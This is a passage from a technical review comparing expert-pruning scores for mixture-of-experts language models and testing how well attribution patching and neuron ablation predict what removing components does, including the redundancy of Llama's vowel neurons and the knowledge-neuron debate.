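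| Average gate weight when selected | 70.2 | 72.4 | 55.4 | 54.8 |

Weighting by frequency improved the results in all four columns, by up to 11 points. With equal weights, a method can use up places on reproducing experts that the model rarely uses. But when half of the experts were removed, PEEP got most of the same gain by using the average gate weight, which does not include frequency. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, weighting by frequency changed the averages by less than a point in either direction.

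The calibration text again affected the results. Wang and colleagues calibrated on English web pages for all the general tests, including C-Eval, a set of exam questions in Chinese. When PEEP was used to remove a quarter of Qwen3's experts, adding the frequency weight raised the model's score on HellaSwag, an English test of common sense, from 67.1 to 80.5 per cent, but lowered its C-Eval score from 71.3 to 68.3. Across both models, both methods and both pruning levels, the frequency weight lowered the C-Eval score in seven of eight cases.

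### Learning which experts to keep

*Reconstruction-Optimized Expert Pruning for Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (Markovic-Voronov, Prastakos and colleagues, 2026) uses gradients to choose which experts to keep. Its method, OptEP, multiplies each expert's routing score by a variable z, which is 1 if the expert is kept and 0 if it is removed. OptEP lets z take any value in between and adjusts all the variables together by gradient descent to make the layer's output as close as possible to the original. It then keeps the experts with the largest z values.

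They show that ranking experts by a fixed score is a first-order approximation to this procedure. The score is minus the derivative of the reconstruction error with respect to z at one reference point, so it closely resembles gate sensitivity with the layer's reconstruction error as the target. OptEP instead tracks the derivatives as they change, so an expert's value falls if another expert in the set already performs the same function.

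The table compares some of their results, all with calibration text from the same kind of task as the test. The OptEP column shows results for their main version, before any retraining of the experts.

| Model and test | Experts kept per layer | Frequency | REAP | OptEP | Unpruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, mathematics | 32 of 128 | 1.4 | 76.1 | 83.5 | 96.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, mathematics | 64 of 128 | 66.3 | 94.7 | 95.5 | 96.4 |
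| Qwen3-30B-A3B, code | 48 of 128 | 0.0 | 38.4 | 48.9 | 60.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, code | 96 of 128 | 61.4 | 59.8 | 61.4 | 60.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, mathematics | 4 of 8 | 8.8 | 11.5 | 12.9 | 47.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, mathematics | 6 of 8 | 9.0 | 23.6 | 25.3 | 47.6 |

Choosing experts by routing frequency did as well as OptEP on code when a quarter of Qwen3's experts were removed, but it failed completely when more than half were removed. In Mixtral with six experts kept, it did worse than random deletion, which scored 20.2 per cent. Calibration text that matches the test is therefore not enough to make routing frequency reliable under heavy pruning.

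This version of OptEP also counteracts routing frequency. It weights each token by the sum of 1/n over the experts selected for it, where n is the number of tokens routed to each expert, so mistakes on tokens that use rare experts count more. The weighting improved the result over an unweighted version in 16 of 22 settings, by up to 9 points. Wang and colleagues found the opposite adjustment useful, but their unweighted method ignored how often the router uses each expert. OptEP's unweighted error already reflects frequency because it adds up mistakes over real tokens.

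OptEP's advantage over REAP seems to come from judging experts as a set rather than from using gradients as such. Mixtral has only eight experts per layer, so Markovic-Voronov and colleagues could test every possible set and pick the one with the lowest reconstruction error. This gave accuracies within 3 points of OptEP's. Gradients make judging experts as a set practical when there are 128 of them. DiEP, another method that learns what to prune, beat frequency in three of four tests on Mixtral but trailed OptEP in all four.

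Results for frequency also vary widely between studies. Three studies used routing frequency on mathematical text to remove half of the experts from a version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, then tested the pruned model on the 500 problems of MATH-500. Wang and colleagues, who calibrated on 32 elementary word problems, got 27.4 per cent, compared with 90.0 for the unpruned model. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues calibrated on the model's own correct solutions to a broader set of problems and got 66.3, compared with 96.4. Liu and colleagues calibrated on half a million tokens of mathematical training text and got 76.4, compared with 80.2. The studies differ in other ways too, but even "mathematical text" seems too loose a description of the text on which to measure routing frequency.

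### Pairs of experts

Tseng and colleagues also score experts by contribution, but they add the damage from removing experts that contribute on the same tokens. For each pair of experts, they multiply the two contributions, g(i)‖f(i)‖ and g(j)‖f(j)‖, and average the product over tokens to get F(i, j). The estimated damage from removing a set is the sum of F(i, j) over every ordered pair in it, including each expert paired with itself. Without the pairs of different experts, the method makes nearly the same choices as REAP.

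Suppose removing expert 1 or expert 2 alone does damage of 1.0, and removing expert 3 alone does damage of 1.2. If experts 1 and 2 often act on the same tokens and F(1, 2) is 0.5, removing both does damage of 1.0 + 1.0 + 2 × 0.5 = 3.0. Removing experts 1 and 3, which never act together, does damage of only 2.2. Choosing the two experts with the lowest individual damage would therefore remove 1 and 2, the more damaging pair.

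Tseng and colleagues tested HOPE on three models with up to 122 billion parameters, using code and records of software engineering work as calibration text. They compared five scores in 54 conditions. HOPE had the best average rank, 2.07, and frequency came last in 43 conditions. HOPE's lead over REAP was greatest when 40 or 50 per cent of the experts were removed, and reached 6.1 points on long programming tasks. MAN, which they tested independently of its inventors, performed well under light pruning but did relatively worse under heavy pruning.

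Their theory calls for averaging F(i, j) over all tokens, which would give more weight to pairs that the router selects often. But they average only over the tokens where both experts are active, to avoid undervaluing rare but strong pairs. REAP does the same for single experts. The score that estimates damage on the calibration text includes frequency, but both methods leave it out to protect what that text seldom uses.

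HOPE also uses only the lengths of the experts' outputs, not their directions. Two experts whose outputs largely cancel get the same F as two that reinforce each other, although removing the first pair would change the layer's output much less. If two experts are always active together and produce the same output, this makes HOPE more likely to keep both, whereas PEEP would keep one.

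## Does either score predict what removal does, and what does removal show?

Engineers who prune a model judge a score by how well the smaller model works. Localisation makes claims about particular components, so it needs a score that is high where removing a component changes the behaviour and low where it does not. Activation times gradient meets this standard exactly in a linear network. But real networks are nonlinear and often contain several components that do the same job, and both facts make scores less reliable predictors of the effects of removal. Duplication also makes those effects harder to interpret.

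### Saturation

The three-component network's output was y = 0.1a + 3b + 10c. Suppose the network now puts y through a sigmoid, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and the result is the probability of some answer. On an input where A and B are both active, a is 1 and b is 2, so y is 6.1 and the probability is 0.998.

The sigmoid is almost flat at this point, with a slope of about 0.0022, so B's gate sensitivity is 2 × 3 × 0.0022, or about 0.013. But removing B lowers y to 0.1 and the probability to 0.525, a drop of 0.47. The gradient underestimates the effect by a factor of 35 because of saturation. The probability is so close to its limit that only a large change in y moves it much.

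Saturation can also reverse a ranking. Suppose B's five active inputs are all among the 90 on which A is active. On the other 85, y is only 0.1, where the sigmoid is steep, so A's gate sensitivity is about 0.025 on each of them. The averages over all 100 inputs are:

| Score | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Activation frequency | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Gate sensitivity | 0.0212 | 0.0007 |
| Effect of removal | 0.0212 | 0.0236 |

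The count and the gradient both put A far ahead, yet removing B does slightly more.

Integrated gradients avoid this error because they average the slope between the baseline and the actual activation. If b rises from 0 to 2 while a stays at 1, averaging over five evenly spaced points gives B a score of 0.472, compared with a true effect of 0.473. If a and b rise together, B scores 0.490 and A scores 0.008. The two scores add up to the effect of removing both, but A's score is about 35 times the effect of removing A alone.

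A researcher could also use y as the target instead of the probability, which would make the gate sensitivities exact again. This works here because the flat section is at the end of the network. Changing the target would not fix flat sections earlier in the network.

### Two failures of attribution patching

Kramár and colleagues tested attribution patching on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They scored each neuron separately at every token, so a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, has 2.7 billion candidates. They worried mainly about important components with low scores. High scores for unimportant components are easier to fix, because directly patching the highest-scoring components reveals these errors.

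They found that saturated attention causes many of the misses. For each token, an attention head compares a query, which is a list of numbers, with a key, another such list, from each available token. A softmax turns the results into attention weights. When only one key changes, the softmax acts as a sigmoid. A patch that moves the sigmoid's input from 6.1 to 0.1 lowers the attention weight by 0.47, but the gradient predicts a drop of 0.013, as it did for B.

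The correction recomputes the attention weights with the patched query or key, then multiplies the actual change in the weights by the gradient with respect to those weights, so the linear approximation applies only after the softmax. Correcting all the queries and keys takes less computation than two extra forward passes.

The gradient score can also miss a neuron whose direct effect on the output is nearly cancelled by its indirect effect, which comes from changing what later layers do. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, for a total of 0.10. If the gradient overstates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true total.

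To deal with this, Kramár and colleagues use a method called GradDrop, which blocks the gradient through one layer at a time, recomputes every score, and averages the absolute values. It needs one backward pass per layer. When the layer that carries the indirect effect is blocked, the neuron in the example scores 1.00 and no longer looks unimportant. On a prompt about cities and countries, GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of three neurons that the ordinary score had missed. Two of them had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, a sign of heavy cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so this kind of cancellation can't explain why the ordinary score missed it.

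The combined method, AtP*, found the most important components with less compute than the alternatives tested. On two simple prompts, it missed only a small minority of them, whereas ordinary attribution patching badly underrated many components, especially queries and keys. For neurons scored over many prompts, the AtP* paper recommends the ordinary version, since cancellation tends to depend on the prompt and matters less in an average. The paper tests whether the scores rank components correctly, but presents no evidence on how close the estimated effects are in size to the real ones.

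### Errors that remain

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the remaining error to the rest of the network, not to the neuron's own activation function. They compared the curvature of a neuron's activation function with the curvature of the final output as the neuron's activation changes. The output's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large, and their correlation was only 0.04. Correcting the estimates with the activation function's curvature made them worse.

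They add the next term of the Taylor series:

estimated change = slope × d + ½ × curvature × d²

Here d is the change in the activation, and the curvature is that of the whole remaining network. If the second term is large relative to the first, that is a sign that the first term alone is unreliable. For B in the saturated example, the first term is 0.013 and the second is 0.040, a ratio of 3, so the sign is correct. But adding the second term raises the estimate to only 0.053, when the true drop is 0.47. Zhang and Wang therefore also split the change into several steps and apply the formula at each one. Five steps give 0.46 for B. On Llama-3.1-8B, the five-step version reduced the error by up to 82 per cent.

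The errors also recur across prompts. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) gives an example from GPT-2 in which four components accounted for 80 per cent of the total error, and a component's error tended to be similar from one prompt to the next. Adding more prompts doesn't average out this kind of error. But patching the components exactly on a few prompts shows how far off each estimate usually is, and subtracting that error corrects the estimates for the other prompts. In tests on factual questions, this cut the error in the components' average effects by 75 to 79 per cent.

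Nanda suspected that normalisation, the step that rescales a token's list of numbers, was a major cause of attribution patching's inaccuracy. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) tested this by comparing GPT-2 Small with a version retrained to work without normalisation. Attribution patching was about as inaccurate in both. The experiment patched a token's entire list of numbers, a case in which the method is known to perform badly.

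*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) reports an even worse result for π0.5, a robot-control model that takes images and written instructions. Across its layers, the correlation between estimated and actual patching effects was 0.09, not significantly different from zero. For one kind of change to the instructions, attribution patching predicted the largest positive effect, but the actual effect was negative. Both of these studies changed large parts of a model at once, so neither shows how well the method works on single neurons.

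### Single neurons are often almost linear

Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2024), in *Neuron Empirical Gradient*, tested this more directly. They gave seven language models factual questions, shifted one neuron's activation by up to 2 in either direction, and recorded the probability of the correct word. They called a neuron linear if the correlation between the shift and the probability was at least 0.95 in absolute value. Between 92 and 97 per cent of randomly chosen neurons met this threshold in six of the models, but only 65 per cent did in Qwen2.5-7B.

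This supports gradient scores, which assume a constant slope. However, removing a neuron can change its activation by much more than 2. *Linear Effect of Neuron Activations in Transformer-based Language Models*, an earlier report by Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga, gives an average activation range of −21.6 to 7.13 in Llama-2-7B. The correlations also fell as the shifts grew.

Random neurons may be linear because most of them do very little. To address this, the earlier report tests the 1,000 neurons with the steepest gradients on each prompt, and their correlations averaged close to 0.99 for shifts of up to 2. But saturated neurons have shallow gradients, so this test leaves them out, even though their gradients are the most misleading.

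The measured slopes closely matched the ordinary gradients in size (average correlation 0.961) but often had the opposite sign. Zhao and colleagues got a much better match by multiplying the gradient by the sign of the activation. This would be expected if a positive shift moved each activation away from zero, as raising a gate above 1 does. Gate sensitivity already includes the activation's sign, so it doesn't need this correction.

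Zhao and colleagues also shifted many neurons together by up to 0.5 each. They predicted the combined effect by adding up the neurons' separate effects. These predictions became less accurate as the number of neurons grew, but their correlation with the actual changes was still at least 0.7 for 4,096 neurons. Small changes to many neurons therefore combine fairly predictably, though removing a group of important neurons is a harder test.

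### Gradient scores and learned masks

In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) allow for interactions by adjusting all the scores together. They start every component's score at zero. At each training step they pick a random number k and convert the scores into gates between 0 and 1 that add up to k. A component with a gate of 0.7 keeps 70 per cent of its own activation and takes 30 per cent from a comparison prompt. If the model's preference for the right answer weakens, gradient descent changes the scores. Because k varies, the final ranking should work for sets of any size.

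After one step of simple gradient descent, the method's expected scores match those from a form of integrated gradients, apart from a constant added to every score. With further steps, a component's score can depend on which other components the mask keeps.

Arora and colleagues compared the methods on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. The benchmark keeps the highest-scoring components, replaces the activations of all the others with those from the comparison prompt, and measures how much of the gap between the right and wrong answers' raw scores remains. It repeats this with different numbers of components kept and combines the results. On the public leaderboard, their method scored 5.6 and the next best entry scored 1.95. In their own tests, it also beat every gradient method they tried.

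The size of the lead needs careful interpretation because, as Arora and colleagues point out, the measure has no upper limit and gives most of its weight to large sets. Sets of components that preserved the gap perfectly at every size would score about 1. A score of 5.6 means the selected components often produce a much larger gap in favour of the right answer than the full model does, probably because the method leaves out components that push the output towards the wrong answer.

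They therefore added a second measure, based only on whether the right answer still scores higher than the wrong one, with more weight given to small sets. On this measure, their method did better than integrated gradients for some kinds of component and slightly worse for others. Two older ways of learning masks, when trained for one fixed size, did worse than plain activation times gradient, so training a mask does not guarantee a better ranking. The comparison did not include an activity score.

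### Six neurons that can replace one another

Even a perfect estimate of the effect of removing one component can miss the components behind a behaviour. Shilov and colleagues showed this with the six neurons that make Llama-3.1-8B predict a word starting with a vowel after "an". They took 100 prompts on which the group of six had passed their tests and removed every other feed-forward neuron in the same six layers, except the always-on ones. Then they tried all 64 combinations of the six neurons. The table gives the mean KL divergence from the unchanged model's prediction for some of these combinations.

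| Neurons kept | Mean divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Only those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Only those in layers 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
| All except those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| Only the one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| All except those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 recovers most of the behaviour on its own, yet removing it from the full group makes almost no difference. The same is true of the other five. A researcher who removed them one at a time would conclude that none mattered. Shilov and colleagues call this pattern "redundant voting".

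Voting of this kind can produce saturation. Suppose six neurons each add 2 to a total that starts at −4, and a sigmoid turns the total into the probability of a vowel word. With all six, the total is 8 and the probability is 0.9997. Without one of them it is still 0.998, but without any it is 0.02. Each neuron has a gate sensitivity of only 0.0007, so the six scores add up to 0.004, while removing the whole group lowers the probability by 0.98. (The real neurons are less equal than these.)

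Gradients can still find such neurons. Shilov and colleagues found the group using activation times gradient, probably because their method only required the neurons to rank high within each layer, which doesn't take an accurate estimate. The size of an individual score would have been a poor guide to what the group does.

If a neuron is active mainly after "an", its contrast in activation frequency stays the same no matter how many other neurons do the same job. Activation counts therefore don't overlook redundant neurons, but they also can't distinguish a neuron that works alone from one of six substitutes, or from one whose output no later layer uses. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to remove neurons in combination, which is feasible for six neurons but not for the 86,016 in those layers.

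Redundancy varies from group to group. Removing just one of seven neurons that copy names from earlier in a prompt raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. Researchers therefore have to check whether a component with a small individual effect has substitutes.

### Necessary and sufficient components

A component is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without it, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when the researcher removes everything else under test. Removing one component at a time finds P and Q if the network needs both to produce an answer, because each is then necessary, though neither is sufficient. If either is enough on its own, each is sufficient but not necessary, and removing one at a time misses both.

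As Kramár and colleagues explain, patching an activation from the corrupted run into the clean run tests necessity, and patching in the other direction tests sufficiency. A full account of a behaviour needs both tests, because the neuron in layer 14 would look unimportant in one and central in the other.

Sufficiency also depends on what the researcher leaves in place. The six vowel neurons are sufficient only in a model that still has its attention heads, the always-on neurons and all the neurons in its other 26 layers. They select a suitable kind of word, but identifying what the sentence is about still depends on the rest of the model.

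### General damage

A model that stops writing French after losing a component may have lost only that ability, or it may now work badly in every language. To tell which, the researcher has to test other behaviours too, ideally ones about as difficult as writing French, because general damage may show up first on hard tasks.

The trained gates that Chang and colleagues tested erased the chosen passage better than the other scores but also did more damage to other passages. Whether the neurons they selected count as neurons "for" the chosen passage depends on how much damage to other passages the claim allows.

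### Zero or average

Researchers usually remove a component by setting its activation to zero or to its average, and the choice can reverse the result. In the saturated example, setting B to zero lowers the mean probability over the 100 inputs by 0.024. B's activation is 2 on five inputs and 0 on the rest, so its average is 0.1. Replacing B with this average raises the mean probability by 0.050. The replacement adds 0.3 to y on each of the 95 inputs where B was inactive, and the resulting gain in probability outweighs the loss on the other five.

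For a component that is usually inactive, setting the activation to zero is a more natural choice than replacing it with its average. If the activation is always near 5, setting it to zero would put the network in a state it never normally reaches, and later layers might fail only because they have never received such an input. Using the average avoids this problem and tests whether variation in the component's activation matters.

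A replacement activation taken from a comparison prompt is a value that the component really produces, but the result then applies only to the difference between the two prompts. In one model, Han and colleagues found that accuracy dropped much less when they used average activations than when they used activations from comparison prompts.

### Random baselines

Removing the same number of random neurons shows how much damage any removal of that size would do. When Shilov and colleagues did this for the vowel group, removing six random neurons left most predictions nearly unchanged. But most of the 14,336 neurons in a layer have little effect on any one prediction, so removing a chosen group can easily do more damage than removing a random one.

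A stricter test draws the random neurons from the same layers as the group being tested and matches them to it on activation frequency or score size. Shilov and colleagues came closer to this with their shuffled groups, some of which passed the removal tests. A group could therefore pass a comparison with ordinary random neurons because a few of its members are generally influential. The test should also use new prompts, because a researcher who tries thousands of groups will find some that pass by luck.

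### Finding a fact and changing it

Some researchers have also tested localisation by editing the model. If a layer stores a fact, changing that layer's weights should be a good way to change the fact.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* using causal tracing, which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in 2022. Causal tracing adds noise to the model's representation of a subject, such as the name of a city, then restores the original activations in one place at a time to see where this brings back the correct answer. Meng and colleagues had found strong effects in middle feed-forward layers and used this to justify editing facts there.

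Hase and colleagues compared each layer's tracing effect with how well an edit to that layer changed the fact. The tracing effect was almost no help in choosing which layer to edit, and a layer's position in the model was a far better guide. They then designed editing tasks that more closely resembled tracing, including one in which the edit had to restore the right answer despite the noise. The tracing effect was somewhat more useful there, but the choice of layer still mattered much more.

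This doesn't show that causal tracing finds the wrong layers, because changing an answer is a different task from finding what produces it. In the network with three components, C is never active, so removing it changes nothing. But raising its activation to 0.6 would add 6 to y and make up for the loss of B. C is therefore a good place to edit, and the bare activation gradient ranks it first. Gate sensitivity gives it a score of zero, which is correct for removal.

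The same argument means that a successful edit is weak evidence of where a function was. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) adjusted the outputs of attention heads to change a model's behaviour. Heads picked at random worked about as well as heads that a localisation method had selected.

The two questions can still be related. Dai and colleagues could sometimes replace a fact by editing its knowledge neurons, but never by editing random ones, so their scores helped find places to edit. Hase and colleagues' result doesn't contradict this, because it concerns whole layers and a different localisation method.

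### The dispute over knowledge neurons

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, questioned whether knowledge neurons hold facts. They applied the same search to grammar, such as the choice between "this" and "these", and found small sets of neurons there too. Changing those neurons' activations usually shifted the answers' probabilities without changing which answer was more likely. They also found that facts edited with Meng and colleagues' method often failed to carry over when the prompt reversed the relation or used a synonym. They concluded that the idea of knowledge neurons is at best an oversimplification.

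The grammar result casts more doubt on the name "knowledge neurons" than on the score. The score measures how much each neuron contributes to the probability of an answer, whatever the question, so it should find neurons for "these" as readily as for "Dublin". But a high score is no reason to call the first kind grammatical and the second kind knowledge. Both may just make certain words more likely in certain contexts.

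The small effects are consistent with Dai and colleagues' finding that suppressing a fact's neurons lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29 per cent on average. Such a fall would reduce a probability of 0.60 to 0.43, which is often still the highest. Redundancy may explain why the rest of the model still produces the answer. It also suggests that two to five neurons are too few to suppress. Arora, Wu and colleagues needed about 100 to control subject-verb agreement.

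Zhao and colleagues go further in their earlier report and argue that no "decisive" knowledge neurons exist. They added up the sizes of the neurons' slopes, starting with the largest, and the total kept rising until it included nearly every neuron. However, a slope measures how much a neuron *could* change the answer, and an inactive neuron like C can have a steep one. Many neurons could therefore influence the answer even if only a few supply most of the influence on a given prompt.

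Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) offered a partial defence of localisation in *Knowledge Localization: Mission Not Accomplished?*. They found that different wordings of the same fact often depend on different neurons, and proposed that the neurons are tied to the question rather than the fact. On this view, the original search, which kept only the neurons shared by most wordings, was looking for something that often doesn't exist. To claim that certain neurons hold a fact, a researcher should therefore remove them and test the model on wordings that were not used to choose them.
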